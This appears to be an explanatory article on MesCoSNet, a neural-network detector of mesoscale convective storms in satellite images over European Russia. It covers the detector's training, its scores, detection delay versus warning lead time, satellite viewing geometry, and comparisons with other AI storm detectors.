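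In the second step, ResNet-152 extracts features from the layers. This deep convolutional network was already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Edges and textures occur in both photographs and cloud images, so reusing a trained network, known as transfer learning, reduces the number of labelled storms needed. The researchers made the satellite data resemble colour photographs because they were reusing this network.

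**3. Combine several scales.** A feature pyramid arranges the results in levels from fine to coarse. The fine levels help locate small objects, and the coarse ones help recognise large objects. The original RetinaNet has five levels, each with half the resolution of the one before. Lin and colleagues found in early tests that using only the last layer of the feature extractor gave poor results.

**4. Score and adjust candidate boxes.** The program covers the image with a grid of candidate boxes, called anchors. The original design has nine at each grid position, in three sizes and three shapes, or about 100,000 per image. One small network estimates the probability that each box contains an MCS, and another estimates how to move and resize the box to fit the system better.

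5. Many candidate boxes overlap the same storm, so the original RetinaNet keeps the box with the highest confidence score and removes others that overlap it by more than a set amount. The output is a list of the remaining boxes and their scores.

One reviewer found the manuscript's explanation of RetinaNet hard to follow and recommended a major revision, though most of their other comments were about formatting. The reviewer recommended publication in the second round.

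The rectangles fit the elliptical labels imperfectly. An ellipse whose axes are parallel to the sides of its box fills 79% of it. If the ellipse is twice as long as it is wide and lies diagonally, it fills only 63%, so over a third of the box is outside the storm. Krinitskiy and colleagues suggest that a later network could predict the ellipse directly. Another option would be a detector built on RetinaNet for rotated objects, which the 2026 review describes.

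### Why rare storms upset training

Training adjusts the network's filters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the experts' labels. For each candidate box, the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the network's predicted probability for the correct answer. The loss is 0.105 when $p = 0.9$ and 2.303 when $p = 0.1$.

But nearly all boxes contain no storm. Suppose an image has 100,000 background boxes that the network already classifies fairly well, at $p = 0.9$, and ten storm boxes that it gets badly wrong, at $p = 0.1$. The background boxes contribute 10,536 to the total loss and the storm boxes contribute 23, or 0.2% of the total. The network can therefore reduce the loss much more by raising $p$ slightly for background boxes than by learning to recognise storms. It may even learn to detect no storms at all.

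Some detectors avoid this by working in two stages. The first selects one or two thousand promising boxes, and the second examines those more carefully. RetinaNet examines all the boxes in one stage but changes the loss. Lin and colleagues call their version the focal loss:

$$\mathrm{FL} = -\alpha\,(1-p)^{\gamma}\,\ln p$$

The factor $(1-p)^\gamma$ shrinks the loss of boxes that the network already classifies well. With $\gamma = 2$, a box at $p = 0.9$ keeps 1% of its cross-entropy loss, while a box at $p = 0.1$ keeps 81%. Ignoring $\alpha$, the background in the example then contributes 105 to the loss and the storms 19, so the storms' share rises from 0.2% to 15%. Once the network reaches $p = 0.99$ on the background, the background's contribution falls to 0.1, and almost all of the remaining loss comes from the storms.

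The weight $\alpha$ balances objects against background. Lin and colleagues got their best results with $\gamma = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.25$ for objects, which leaves 0.75 for the background. Objects can have the smaller weight, even though they are rarer, because the other factor has already removed most of the background's influence.

"Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection" reports tests of the loss on COCO, a standard set of photographs of everyday objects. With ordinary cross-entropy and default starting values, training failed. Starting the network with a low estimate for every box, about 1%, fixed this and gave an average precision of 30.2%. Choosing the best $\alpha$ raised the precision to 31.1%, and adding the focal factor raised it to 34.0%. In a separate comparison with a larger network, the focal loss reached 36.0%, against 32.8% for the best version of a method that trains only on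 the hardest boxes. The results changed little for values of $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 5.

On satellite images, the difficult background boxes are probably those with old anvils or thick frontal cloud, which look much like an active MCS. Focusing on them makes sense, but it also makes labelling errors more harmful. If the experts overlooked a real storm, it counts as background in training. The more confidently the network recognises that storm, the lower its $p$ for the supposedly correct answer, and the larger the loss. Lin and colleagues contrast the focal loss with methods that reduce the influence of outliers. This could be a weakness for DaMesCoS-ETR, whose labels come from a search that began with damage reports.

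### Training on a small dataset

The researchers first trained only the new parts of the network for 48 passes through the data (epochs), leaving the ResNet filters unchanged. They then trained the whole network. The new parts started with random values and made large errors, which could have spoiled what the filters had learned from photographs if everything had been trained together from the start.

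The researchers' program also flipped and rotated the images at random, shifted them by up to 10%, skewed and blurred them, and blanked out small rectangles. These changes discourage the network from memorising individual storms, but they don't add any new weather to the data.

The researchers assigned whole days of images to either training or testing. Two images taken 15 minutes apart are nearly the same, so a random split would have made the test too easy by putting near-copies of training images in it. A storm that lasts past midnight can still end up in both sets, but this affects few images. They repeated the procedure with seven different divisions of the days and averaged the scores.

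Before this, the researchers had chosen the network's settings by training and checking it on a single split of the same dataset. Some of the days used to choose the settings were therefore probably also in the later tests, which may make the scores slightly too high. Holding back some days until the end would have avoided the problem, but with only 205 tracks, holding back many would have left much less data for training.

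### The scores

MesCoSNet had a true positive rate, or probability of detection, of 0.61 and a false alarm ratio of 0.36. Out of 100 labels, it would find 61 and also mark about 34 places where the experts had drawn no storm. If both scores come from the same counts, the critical success index is 0.45.

The mean average precision was 0.75. It can be higher than the true positive rate of 0.61 because it covers every confidence setting, not just one. The score suggests that the network could find more storms at lower confidence settings, though with more false alarms. Even perfect precision up to a recall of 0.61 would contribute only 0.61 to the average precision. The other 0.14 must come from lower confidence settings, where precision would normally be at most 0.64. Recall must therefore reach at least 0.83 at some setting, provided all the scores used the same matching rule.

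Krinitskiy and colleagues compare MesCoSNet's score of 0.75 with the scores of about 0.87 that they cite for leading detectors on COCO. They blame the gap on the small dataset and on noise in the satellite images. The comparison is of limited use unless both figures use the same overlap threshold, because a lower threshold would raise the score without improving the detector. Lin and colleagues' RetinaNet, for example, scored 59.1% on COCO at a threshold of 0.5 and 42.3% at 0.75. Krinitskiy and colleagues tuned the threshold for MesCoSNet along with other settings and did not report the value they chose.

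The mean IoU of 0.42 suggests that the boxes often fit loosely. Two squares 100 km wide have this IoU if one is shifted 41 km sideways from the other. If the mean includes false alarms, which may not overlap any label, the correct detections fit better than this average.

MesCoSNet's false alarm ratio would probably be higher in everyday use, because experts found storms on all the labelled days. The labelled images average 2.2 systems each, so MesCoSNet would produce about 1.3 hits and 0.7 false alarms per image. If there were half as many storms but just as many false alarms, the false alarm ratio would rise from 0.36 to 0.53. Quiet days may have fewer clouds that look like storms, which would offset some of the rise.

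Still, counting whole storms was a sensible choice. Krinitskiy and colleagues estimate that only about one pixel in 200 belongs to an MCS, so a program that never marked anything would classify about 99.5% of pixels correctly. They mention two groups that had reported high scores at conferences by counting pixels.

They also suggest training the feature extractor on unlabelled Meteosat images, so that it learns patterns from clouds instead of photographs. Another suggested improvement is to add CAPE and convective inhibition (the energy needed to push air through a stable layer) as inputs. Chernokulsky and Krinitskiy later worked with Blinov and colleagues on a related idea, using machine learning to recognise conditions favourable for hail from fields of weather variables.

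### A map of summer storms

The group then ran MesCoSNet on Meteosat images from May to September to map how often MCSs occur over European Russia. The paper's abstract gives the period as 2014–2020, but the results section and the map caption give 2014–2017. Four such summers contain nearly 59,000 images at 15-minute intervals, over 30 times as many as the experts labelled. The researchers accepted only detections with a confidence of at least 0.85. They calculated how often a detected system covered each point on the map and plotted how the frequency changed over the day in a selected area.

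MesCoSNet's errors matter less for estimating storm frequency than they would in a warning system. In the test, it made 61 correct detections and 34 false ones for every 100 labels, so its total of 95 was nearly right even though many individual detections were wrong. This supports the group's view that an imperfect detector can still estimate frequency. But the map would be wrong if the network missed storms in one region and reported false ones in another, even if the total was correct. The balance between misses and false alarms could also change on ordinary days or with the stricter confidence threshold.

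Krinitskiy and colleagues think the map most probably overestimates the frequency, because they did not combine repeated detections of the same system. A storm that stays over a town for two hours counts about eight times. Counting this way is correct for estimating how much of the time the town lies under an MCS, but not for estimating how many systems pass over it. The rectangles add to the overestimate because their corners extend beyond the storms. The map also covers only roughly round systems, so squall lines are largely missing.

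One could first compare the map with the *27-Year Dataset of European Warm-Season Mesoscale Convective Systems*, which covers the same months from 1998 to 2024 and does not rely on cloud patterns. The dataset extends only as far east as 40°E, so the comparison would leave much of European Russia unchecked.

The other peer reviewer asked what the work's practical outcome was, which systems the group had identified, and what readers should do with the information. The published paper presents the labelling program, the public dataset and the detector as tools for further research, and the map as a demonstration. Neither reviewer questioned the scores or the unreported overlap threshold.

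### How well it could find young systems

Krinitskiy and colleagues did not measure how soon MesCoSNet finds a storm after it begins, and this can't be worked out from the overall scores. Each track has about 18 labels, and roughly two of them, or 11%, come from the storm's first half hour. A detector that missed all of these early labels could still reach a true positive rate of 0.89. MesCoSNet missed 39% of all labels, so it could have missed most storms in their first half hour.

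The labels are useful for early detection because the experts traced each storm back to its beginning, so the dataset includes clouds that nobody would have recognised as an MCS at the time. But the network processes each image separately, so it cannot distinguish a small cloud that is growing quickly from one that is fading. In *MCSDNet*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) criticise most MCS detectors for relying on single images.

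The candidate boxes may also be too large for young storms. In the original RetinaNet, the smallest square box is 32 pixels wide, which is 96 km at 3 km per pixel. A new storm system 30 km across fills less than 10% of that box. The original training rule treats any candidate with an overlap below 0.4 as background, so the network would be trained to ignore that storm even though an expert had labelled it. A square system would have to be at least 68 km wide to count as a match. With these settings, MesCoSNet would have learned almost nothing from the youngest storms in its dataset. Smaller boxes or enlarged images would solve the problem, but Krinitskiy and colleagues give neither their box sizes nor the pixel size of their processed images.

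## What detection 15 to 30 minutes after the start means in practice

MIPT and the Obukhov Institute reported in 2026 that their detector finds storm systems 15 to 30 minutes after they start. This is a detection delay, not a lead time, which is the time between a warning and the event. A system that is half an hour old may still be an hour away from its worst weather, so detecting it after it starts can still help forecasters warn people.

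A detection delay is easy to confuse with a warning lead time because both are given as 15 to 30 minutes. Tao and colleagues report that their network for convective initiation allows warnings 15 to 30 minutes in advance, which they checked against echoes from ground-based radar. If a storm's first echo appears at 14:20, a network with that lead over the radar marks the storm between 13:50 and 14:05, while a detector that runs 15 to 30 minutes behind the echo marks it between 14:35 and 14:50.

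### When the clock starts

That comparison works only if both groups count from the first radar echo, but researchers define the start of a storm in different ways. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026), which tests a forecasting network called StormScope, counts a storm's age from its first radar echo. The experts who labelled images for MesCoSNet traced each system back through the satellite archive to the earliest cloud they could connect with it. Some trackers count a system as started only when its cold cloud reaches 40,000 km².

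A system might produce its first tall cloud at 14:00 and its first radar echo at 14:10. If it grows like the example cloud used earlier for the threshold methods, it reaches 40,000 km² at 17:46. An alarm at 14:30 is then 30 minutes late if the start is the first tall cloud, 20 minutes late if it is the first radar echo, and 3 hours and 16 minutes early if it is the moment the system reaches 40,000 km². The measured delay also depends on how far back the expert traces the system. If the images are 15 minutes apart, stopping one image short makes the delay look 15 minutes shorter.

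The interval between images may explain the whole reported delay of 15 to 30 minutes. If the satellite takes an image every 15 minutes, the first to show a new system comes up to 15 minutes after the start, and the second comes 15 to 30 minutes after it. A detector that needed two images to recognise growth would therefore mark systems 15 to 30 minutes after the start at the earliest. Chernokulsky and colleagues used 15-minute images in 2019, as did MesCoSNet, but the 2026 detector may use a different interval.

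The delay may instead be measured from the first image on which an expert marked the system. With images every 15 minutes, the detector would then find the system one or two images later. The system could have begun up to 15 minutes before that first marked image, so it would be 15 to 45 minutes old when detected.

An average delay also depends on how researchers treat storms that the detector finds late or misses. Suppose ten systems form, and the program marks three after 15 minutes, three after 30 and four after 90. The mean delay is 49.5 minutes, but it falls to 22.5 if the researchers count only systems found within the first hour. The share of all systems found by a certain age would be clearer, in this case 30% by 15 minutes and 60% by 30 minutes. The choice of measure could make a large difference for a detector like MesCoSNet, which, according to Krinitskiy and colleagues, missed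 39% of the experts' labels.

The storms left out of such an average are probably atypical. In the StormScope tests, both StormScope and the weather model it was compared with were generally better at detecting older storms. One explanation given in *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* is that older storms may belong to well-organised, long-lived systems, which develop more predictably. An average that leaves out the misses may therefore mainly describe the systems that were easiest to recognise.

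### From the first cell to the squall

The following timeline assumes images from a second-generation Meteosat satellite, which starts a new image every 15 minutes. The times are also assumptions, chosen to be plausible for a storm near Moscow. The squall arrives 90 minutes after the start, slightly more than half the median lifetime of 2.75 hours in the labelled dataset for European Russia.

| Time | Event | Age of the system |
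|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The first cell grows into a storm | 0 min |
| 14:11 | The satellite scans the area and records one small, cold cloud top | 11 min |
| 14:26 | The next scan shows that the top has grown and cooled | 26 min |
| 14:33 | The image reaches the forecasting centre | 33 min |
| 14:34 | The program marks the system | 34 min |
| 14:40 | A forecaster issues a warning | 40 min |
| 15:30 | The squall reaches a town | 90 min |

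The town gets 50 minutes' warning. The forecaster receives the detection 34 minutes after the start, but a researcher testing the detector on archived images would normally measure the delay to the time of the scan, which is 26 minutes. The satellite takes about 12 minutes to scan the Earth from south to north and reaches Moscow near the end, so the image that shows Moscow at 14:26 began at 14:15. A researcher who used the image's starting time would get a delay of only 15 minutes, making the detector look 11 minutes faster than it was.

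Computing time hardly matters in this chain. In October 2026, China's weather service presented a model that interprets satellite images of typhoons every 15 minutes and writes its text in 27 seconds (Xinhua, 2026, *Китай представил первую партию моделей ИИ для прогнозирования экстремальных погодных явлений*). The forecaster's six minutes in the timeline are more uncertain. A forecaster who trusts the program may need two minutes, while one who has seen many false alarms may wait for another image. Waiting moves the warning to 14:55 and leaves the town 35 minutes.

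The systems in the labelled dataset travelled at about 71 km an hour on average. At that speed, this storm covers 47 km before the forecaster issues the warning, and anyone it hits along that stretch gets no warning. It covers 17 of those kilometres after the second scan, so the forecaster has to warn places well ahead of the box on the screen.

### What faster imaging would gain

The table shows how the interval between scans changes the result for squalls that come 90 and 45 minutes after the start. It uses the timeline's assumptions that the detector needs two images and that delivery, processing and the forecaster's decision take 14 minutes in total.

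| Imaging interval | Age at second image | Age at warning | Lead time, squall at 90 min | Lead time, squall at 45 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 5–10 min | 19–24 min | 66–71 min | 21–26 min |
| 10 min | 10–20 min | 24–34 min | 56–66 min | 11–21 min |
| 15 min | 15–30 min | 29–44 min | 46–61 min | 1–16 min |
| 30 min | 30–60 min | 44–74 min | 16–46 min | 1 min at most |

Using images taken every 5 minutes instead of every 15 allows detection 15 minutes earlier on average. The extra time helps with the later squall but probably isn't decisive. With the earlier one, it can give people time to get indoors or move away from trees when the warning would otherwise arrive with the wind.

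The table's figures for fast imaging are optimistic, though, because two images taken five minutes apart may show too little growth to separate a future MCS from an ordinary cloud. A cloud top rising at 5 metres per second cools by only about 10 °C in five minutes, a third of the change over 15. If the detector needs images spanning 15 minutes however often the satellite scans, 5-minute images allow it to mark the system at an age of 15 to 20 minutes, on average five minutes earlier than with 15-minute images.

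More frequent satellite images can shorten the delay only so far. At the 2.5-minute interval planned for Europe, the second image would come within five minutes of the storm system's start. The largest part of the delay would then be the 14 minutes for delivery, processing and the decision, so a weather service would gain more by shortening those steps.

### How satellites view Russia

The slanted view that geostationary satellites have of Russia enlarges the pixels and also shifts tall clouds on the map, because the line of sight that touches a cloud top continues past it and meets the ground some distance behind. For a place at latitude $\varphi$, whose longitude differs from the satellite's by $\Delta\lambda$, the viewing angle $\theta$ from the vertical and the shift $d$ of a cloud top at height $h$ follow from

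$$\cos\gamma = \cos\varphi\,\cos\Delta\lambda, \qquad \tan\theta = \frac{\sin\gamma}{\cos\gamma - 0.151}, \qquad d \approx h\tan\theta$$

Here $\gamma$ is the angle, measured at the Earth's centre, between the place and the point directly below the satellite, and 0.151 is the Earth's radius divided by the radius of the orbit. For Moscow and a Meteosat satellite at 0° longitude, $\theta$ is 72 degrees and $\tan\theta$ is about 3. A storm top 10 km high therefore appears about 30 km from its true position.

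The next table applies this geometry to a round storm system over Moscow that is 30 km across. The third column gives the width of an infrared pixel at the point directly below the satellite.

| Satellite and longitude | Full image every | Pixel width | Pixels covering the system | Shift of a 10 km top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-generation Meteosat, 0° | 15 min | 3 km | 20 | 30 km |
| Second-generation Meteosat, 45.5°E | 15 min | 3 km | 29 | 20 km |
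| Third-generation Meteosat, 0° | 10 min | 2 km | 45 | 30 km |
| Elektro-L N3, 76°E | 15–30 min | 4 km | 11 | 31 km |

Directly below a second-generation Meteosat, the same system would cover 79 pixels. With 20 pixels, a detector can still find a cold patch and follow its growth, but it has little chance of recognising details within it. EUMETSAT, the European satellite operator, keeps a second-generation satellite over the Indian Ocean at 45.5°E, which has a better view of Moscow than the one at 0°. The 5-minute scans of Europe help with timing but don't make the pixels smaller.

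The shift always points away from the satellite. Over Moscow, a storm appears too far north-east in images from a Meteosat at 0° and too far north-west in images from Elektro-L N3, so the same cloud top appears at two places 42 km apart. A program can correct the position using the height of the cloud top, estimated from its brightness temperature. Over Moscow, a 1 km error in height leaves a 3 km error in the position on the ground.

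Tests of a detector can easily miss this problem. If experts draw their labels on the same images that the network processes, the labels and the detector's boxes have the same shift and still match. The error appears only when a forecaster lays the detector's box over a map of towns. An uncorrected shift of 30 km is as wide as the young system, so the warning could go to the wrong district.

A slanted view can also hide clouds. A Meteosat at 0° longitude views Moscow from the south-west, so the edge of an anvil 10 km high hides clouds with tops at 5 km for up to 15 km to the north-east. A storm moving in that direction would often grow new cells there.

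Farther east, the view from 0° gets much worse. A storm top over Yekaterinburg appears more than 80 km out of place, and Novosibirsk is below the satellite's horizon. Russia's Elektro-L satellites fill much of this gap. Российская газета lists three of them at 14.5°W, 76°E and 165.8°E. The one at 76°E reduces the shift over Yekaterinburg to about 23 km and has a reasonable viewing angle over Novosibirsk. The one at 165.8°E covers the Far East, though a storm top over Yakutsk still appears 41 km out of place. The one at 14.5°W mainly covers the Atlantic and Africa and is of little use for storms in Russia.

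The Elektro-L satellites, including the newest, N5, record ten channels, seven of them infrared, and deliver data every 15 to 30 minutes. At the longer interval, the first image of a storm system could arrive when the system is already half an hour old, so satellite coverage of a region doesn't guarantee that a detector could match the 2026 detector's time of 15 to 30 minutes there.

Storms in Eurasia form as far north as 65 to 67°N, where geostationary satellites have difficulty registering them, according to *Neural network detection of potential thunderstorm zones from remote sensing data* (2022). At 66°N, a storm top at an altitude of 10 km appears 36 km from its true position even when the satellite is due south, and about 90 km away when the satellite is 50 degrees of longitude to the side. The Russian work therefore uses satellites in polar orbits, which look down more steeply but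 pass too seldom to follow a young storm.

Arktika-M combines a steep view with frequent images. Its two satellites follow elongated orbits that keep them high over the north for hours at a time, so one can take over as the other descends. They image the Arctic and neighbouring regions every 15 to 30 minutes, and Russia plans to add four more by 2031. But a network trained on Meteosat images might not work well on Arktika-M images, because the channels, pixels and viewing angles differ, and the angle also changes as the satellite moves. At the least, researchers would have to test the network again, and they would probably have to label new storms.

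### What radar adds

Weather radar sends out pulses and measures what raindrops and hailstones reflect back. From these reflections, a forecaster can tell how heavy the rain is and, with Doppler measurements, how fast it moves towards or away from the antenna. A satellite image gives only indirect evidence of both. A typical Russian radar repeats its full scan about every 10 minutes.

Satellites have an advantage over ground radar at the very beginning, when a cloud has grown but contains few large drops. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology make this point in The Standard's *HKUST develops AI model to warn of severe weather*, noting that ground radar detects a cloud system only once it is large enough. The StormScope work offers indirect support, because its researchers think the network's skill at forecasting new storms over short periods probably comes partly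 from satellite images of growing cumulus clouds, along with weak early radar echoes.

Within radar range, a forecaster could use a satellite detector to decide where to look, then use the next radar scans to confirm the storm or rule it out. *Studies of Signatures of Severe Convective Storms*, by Sprygin (who also worked on MesCoSNet), Kalmykova and colleagues, combines three kinds of evidence over European Russia. It uses overshooting tops and cold rings from Meteosat, the hook and bow shapes on radar that often accompany rotating storms and squalls, and sudden jumps in the number of flashes from lightning networks. Most of these signs appear in storms that are already strong, so they would help more with judging a system the detector has marked than with finding it.

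Satellite detectors are most needed where there is no radar to check them. Radars are expensive, need trained staff and cover a limited area, so they are hard to justify in thinly populated regions. Satellites cover far more ground (*Skillful Nowcasting of Convective Clouds With a Cascade Diffusion Model*, 2025). Even within a radar's range, its observations get worse with distance because the Earth curves away beneath the beam. A beam tilted upwards by half a degree is about 4 km above the ground at a distance of 200 km, too high to measure the wind near the surface.

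Research that relies on radar has the same gaps. Коваленко and Ядров (2025), in *Применение Seq2seq-моделей для прогнозирования развития грозовой деятельности*, use radar data to forecast thunderstorms up to two hours ahead for aircraft crews. Their method needs a radar within range of the storm, while a satellite detector could in principle detect storms along a flight's route across Siberia.

Lightning could provide some of the missing confirmation. The third-generation Meteosat carries the Lightning Imager, which gives Europe its first continuous view of lightning from orbit. *Czech Scientists Verify the Accuracy of Lightning Monitoring from Meteosat Satellites* (Institute of Atmospheric Physics CAS, March 2026) reported that the first scientific validation had confirmed the instrument's high accuracy. Flashes under a small, cold cloud top would be good evidence of a real thunderstorm,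 but not evidence that the storm will grow into an MCS.

### Use by Russian forecasters

Roshydromet, the Russian weather service, already has the satellite data that such a detector would need. Elektro-L images go to two of its centres, including Planeta, which specialises in satellite meteorology. According to Российская газета, the continuous images also support storm warnings and emergency telegrams.

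Its researchers work with neural networks too. *Детектирование облачного покрова с использованием нейронной сети* (Блощинский, Крамарева and Шамилова, 2024), from Planeta's Far Eastern centre in Khabarovsk, describes a network that finds cloud on Arktika-M images. Шишов's 2025 thesis at the Hydrometeorological Centre in Moscow covers the use of satellite data and machine learning to detect and forecast conditions in which ice forms in aircraft engines near deep storm clouds. Neither work marks young MCSs or provides evidence that forecasters use the 2026 detector.

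A tornado program is an example of an automated method entering daily forecasting. Olga Kalmykova, a co-author of the work on storm signatures, developed it at Typhoon, a Roshydromet research organisation in Obninsk. Forecasters in the Krasnodar region had relied mainly on weather maps and their own experience. Her program analyses hundreds or thousands of observations and forecasts tornado danger over the Black Sea. A specialised centre in Sochi uses it for advice, according to the local newspaper Неделя Обнинска (2026), so forecasters still make the decision.

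The newspaper also explains that the public receives so many text messages about storms that never come because forecasters would rather issue an unnecessary warning than miss a real danger. It calls it a strong result when a method catches nine tornadoes out of ten, but says that only 30 to 40% of forecast events happen. At 35%, catching those nine would take about 26 forecasts, 17 of them false.

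MesCoSNet's false alarm ratio of 0.36 looks low by comparison, but storm systems are much more common than tornadoes and many do no damage, so sending every detection straight to people's phones would add many messages to those they already distrust. If detections go to a forecaster as advice, a false one takes up a few minutes of attention, which is much easier to accept when the forecaster can check it against the next radar scan.

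The delay would also matter more in some offices than in others. A forecaster in Moscow with a radar nearby may notice a new storm within 20 minutes, so a detector that marks it after 30 would add nothing. A forecaster responsible for a large area of Siberia may not notice one for an hour. A live trial could measure this by recording, for every storm system in a summer, when the detector marked it and when the forecaster on duty first noticed it.

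## Other AI systems that detect or forecast storms from satellite images

The MIPT and Obukhov detector marks MCSs soon after they start. Other groups use neural networks on satellite images to outline existing systems, detect single storms as they begin, and forecast lightning or cloud for the next few hours. Some of their published scores are much higher than MesCoSNet's and some are lower, largely because the tasks and tests differ.

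### Outlining existing storm systems

Unlike MesCoSNet, which processes each image separately, MCSDNet, presented a year later by Liang and colleagues, processes six at once. The images come from Fengyun-4A, a Chinese geostationary satellite, at 30-minute intervals, so each sequence covers two and a half hours. An encoder shrinks each image and extracts features at several scales. Two modules then relate these features using attention, a calculation of how much each part of the input should influence the others. One module compares places within an image, which helps capture cloud texture, and the other compares the six images, which helps capture growth and movement. A decoder then enlarges the result and classifies every pixel of all six images as MCS or background.

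On 1,507 test sequences from 2018, MCSDNet had a probability of detection of 0.925, a false alarm ratio of 0.065 and a critical success index (CSI) of 0.872. The best single-image network in the same test had a CSI of 0.785. Only one of the four other networks that used all six images beat that score, so the comparison gives limited support to Liang and colleagues' conclusion that methods designed for video do better than the rest. Their tests with parts of MCSDNet removed are better evidence. The CSI was 0.831 with only the module that compares places within an image, and adding the comparison over time raised it to 0.872.

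The spacing of the images also mattered, and 30 minutes worked best. The CSI was 0.793 at 15 minutes and 0.805 at 60 minutes. Liang and colleagues think that clouds change too little in 15 minutes and too much in an hour. Tuning the rest of the network on 30-minute images, if they did so, could also have favoured that spacing. It suits young systems poorly, because a system less than half an hour old appears on only one of the six images.

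The scores may also be higher than MCSDNet would achieve in live use. Like TOOCAN, it uses later images to classify earlier ones, so it classifies the first image in a sequence using images from the next two and a half hours. A forecaster needs the result for the newest image, which has no later images to draw on. Liang and colleagues do not give a separate score for that image.

The labelling method probably raised the scores further. Specialists marked MCSs using temperature limits, usually 215 to 225 K in southern China and 220 to 235 K in the north, together with radar echoes above 25 dBZ (a logarithmic unit of echo strength). Liang and colleagues call the network's input a visible-channel image, but the channel they name, the satellite's twelfth, is the infrared window channel. The network therefore receives the same temperatures that largely determined the labels. Learning a regional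 temperature limit is easier than learning to recognise a forming system that has not yet cooled to that limit.

*MCSeg (v1.0)* (2025) describes a network that covers a much larger area, outlining MCSs on infrared images between 60°S and 60°N, using data from 2011 to 2023. This area includes Moscow but leaves out much of Russia. The network's outlines closely matched those from a threshold method, so it could be a faster substitute. But if it also matches that method on when systems begin, it will detect them just as late. In January 2026 the journal's editor, Emmanouil Flaounas, asked the researchers to show a benefit beyond computing speed, which he did not consider a crucial obstacle to studying MCSs. Earlier detection would be such a benefit.

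IntenseStormNet, a related American network from the Cooperative Institute for Meteorological Satellite Studies (CIMSS) at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, identifies the most intense parts of storms from a visible image, an infrared image and lightning observed from orbit. According to CIMSS's *Forecasting storms with AI*, the network's high probabilities often coincide with reports of severe weather. It relies on many of the same patterns that the Russian experts use, such as overshooting tops and cold U shapes, so it suits mature storms better than new ones.

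### Catching single storms as they begin

Ti-UHRNet, published in March 2026, detects convective initiation, which Tao and colleagues define as a cloud's first radar echo of at least 35 dBZ. A storm can meet this definition and dissipate 40 minutes later without joining a mesoscale convective system (MCS).

The network receives six infrared channels from Fengyun-4A and a map of terrain height, because mountains help push air up. One part extracts fine spatial detail, since a new storm may cover only a few of the satellite's 4 km pixels. Another part uses four of the channels from two images taken 15 minutes apart to match each cloud with its earlier position. The cooling between the two images helps distinguish a growing storm from thin cirrus and stratocumulus (low, lumpy layer cloud), which may have similar temperatures.

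Tao and colleagues were mainly interested in plateaus and mountains, where radars are sparse, so they had to build their labels indirectly:

1. They started with the Chinese satellite centre's automatic list of new storms. Where radar could check it, the list had a probability of detection of 90% but a false alarm ratio of 35%.
2. They deleted every candidate that had no rain within 8 km during the next hour. In eastern China, this cut the false alarm ratio to 7%.
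3. Where radar data existed, they added storms that the list had missed. They placed these labels on satellite images from 10 to 30 minutes before the strong echo appeared.

On 318 test samples, Ti-UHRNet had a probability of detection of 0.954, a false alarm ratio of 0.082 and a CSI of 0.879, all counted by pixel. The group's spatial network, which doesn't use the earlier image, had a CSI of 0.863, so the comparison over time helped only slightly. Leaving out the terrain map lowered the full network's CSI to 0.870. The paper's written definitions swap misses and false alarms. This is probably just a writing error, but if the calculation did the same, the true probability of detection is 0.918 and the false alarm ratio is 0.046, while the CSI is unchanged.

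These results probably overstate the network's accuracy. Tao and colleagues divided the samples at random instead of keeping whole days together, as Krinitskiy and colleagues did, so unless they took other precautions, the same afternoon's storms could appear in both training and testing. The samples also contain more convection than usual, with about 8% of pixels labelled as initiation. The reported scores imply that the network wrongly marks about 0.75% of background pixels. If only 1% of pixels on ordinary days belonged to new storms, the same error rate would give a false alarm ratio of about 0.44.

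The claim of 15 to 30 minutes' notice comes from two cases in 2025. On 10 July, the network marked a small cloud over Chongqing at 14:00, when the radar showed only weak echoes. By 14:15 the echoes had reached 35 to 45 dBZ, and more than 50 in places. On 21 May, it marked clouds over central Yunnan at 12:15. Scattered echoes above 35 dBZ appeared there at 12:30, and strong ones at 12:45. The network also marked clouds in north-western Yunnan at 12:15, but the radar showed nothing there until a weak echo at 12:45. Tao and colleagues counted this as a false alarm.

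Two afternoons are enough to show that such notice is possible, but too few to show how often it occurs. Both warning times are also measured from the time of the satellite image. If delivery, processing and the forecaster's decision took 14 minutes, as in the earlier timeline for Moscow, the 15 minutes of notice in Chongqing would shrink to one.

### Forecasting lightning within the hour

LightningCast uses images from the GOES satellites of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to estimate the probability of lightning at each location within the next 60 minutes. CIMSS developed it with NOAA. *ProbSevere LightningCast* (2022) describes the model, a convolutional network that uses visible, shortwave infrared and longwave infrared channels.

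*NOAA's ProbSevere LightningCast* (Cintineo, Pavolonis and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to label training images without experts deciding which clouds look like storms. An instrument on the same satellite records where lightning flashes occur, so the researchers only have to look up where lightning followed within an hour of each image. This gives far more examples than hand labelling. The third-generation Meteosat's Lightning Imager could probably supply similar labels for Europe, including at least part of western Russia, but predicting MCSs would still need other labels.

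CIMSS reports that LightningCast often gives 15 to 30 minutes' notice of a storm's first flash, measured from when the predicted probability reaches 30 to 40%. A lower threshold gives longer notice but more false alarms. In CIMSS's *Satellite-based AI products in Northern Plains convection*, storms on the border between North and South Dakota had their first flashes about 25 and 30 minutes after the probability reached 25%. If the probabilities are accurate, three out of four places with a 25% forecast get no lightning in the next hour. Notice times measured only for storms that produced lightning leave these cases out.

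The version used in the Dakotas worked with images from a single time, but its probabilities still fell off sharply behind the storms and gradually ahead of them. CIMSS takes this as a sign that the network had learned roughly how storms move. Cloud shape can indicate a storm's motion because an anvil usually spreads downwind. A detector that could work from one image would not have to wait for the next, although cloud shape would help less with very young storms, which have hardly any anvil.

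Thick cloud can also hide growing storms from a satellite, as it did around Dallas and Fort Worth on one April day. Version 1 of LightningCast gave low probabilities until the storms broke through the cloud top. Version 2, which also uses radar data from the part of the cloud at −10 °C, gave 17 more minutes' notice in one area and 5 more in another (CIMSS's *LightningCast v1 vs v2*). Outside the contiguous United States, where radar data are often missing, version 2 did very slightly worse than version 1. MCSs along a front often grow under such cloud, so a satellite detector over Russia would probably find some of them late, however good its network was.

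Forecasters already use LightningCast. NOAA (2025) lists outdoor concerts, rocket launches and cruise-ship boarding among its uses, and organisers of the 2022 World Games in Alabama used it to make decisions about events. In June 2025 it was still experimental, with regular operation planned for 2026. CIMSS had earlier expected regular operation to begin in early 2025.

### Forecasting cloud four hours ahead

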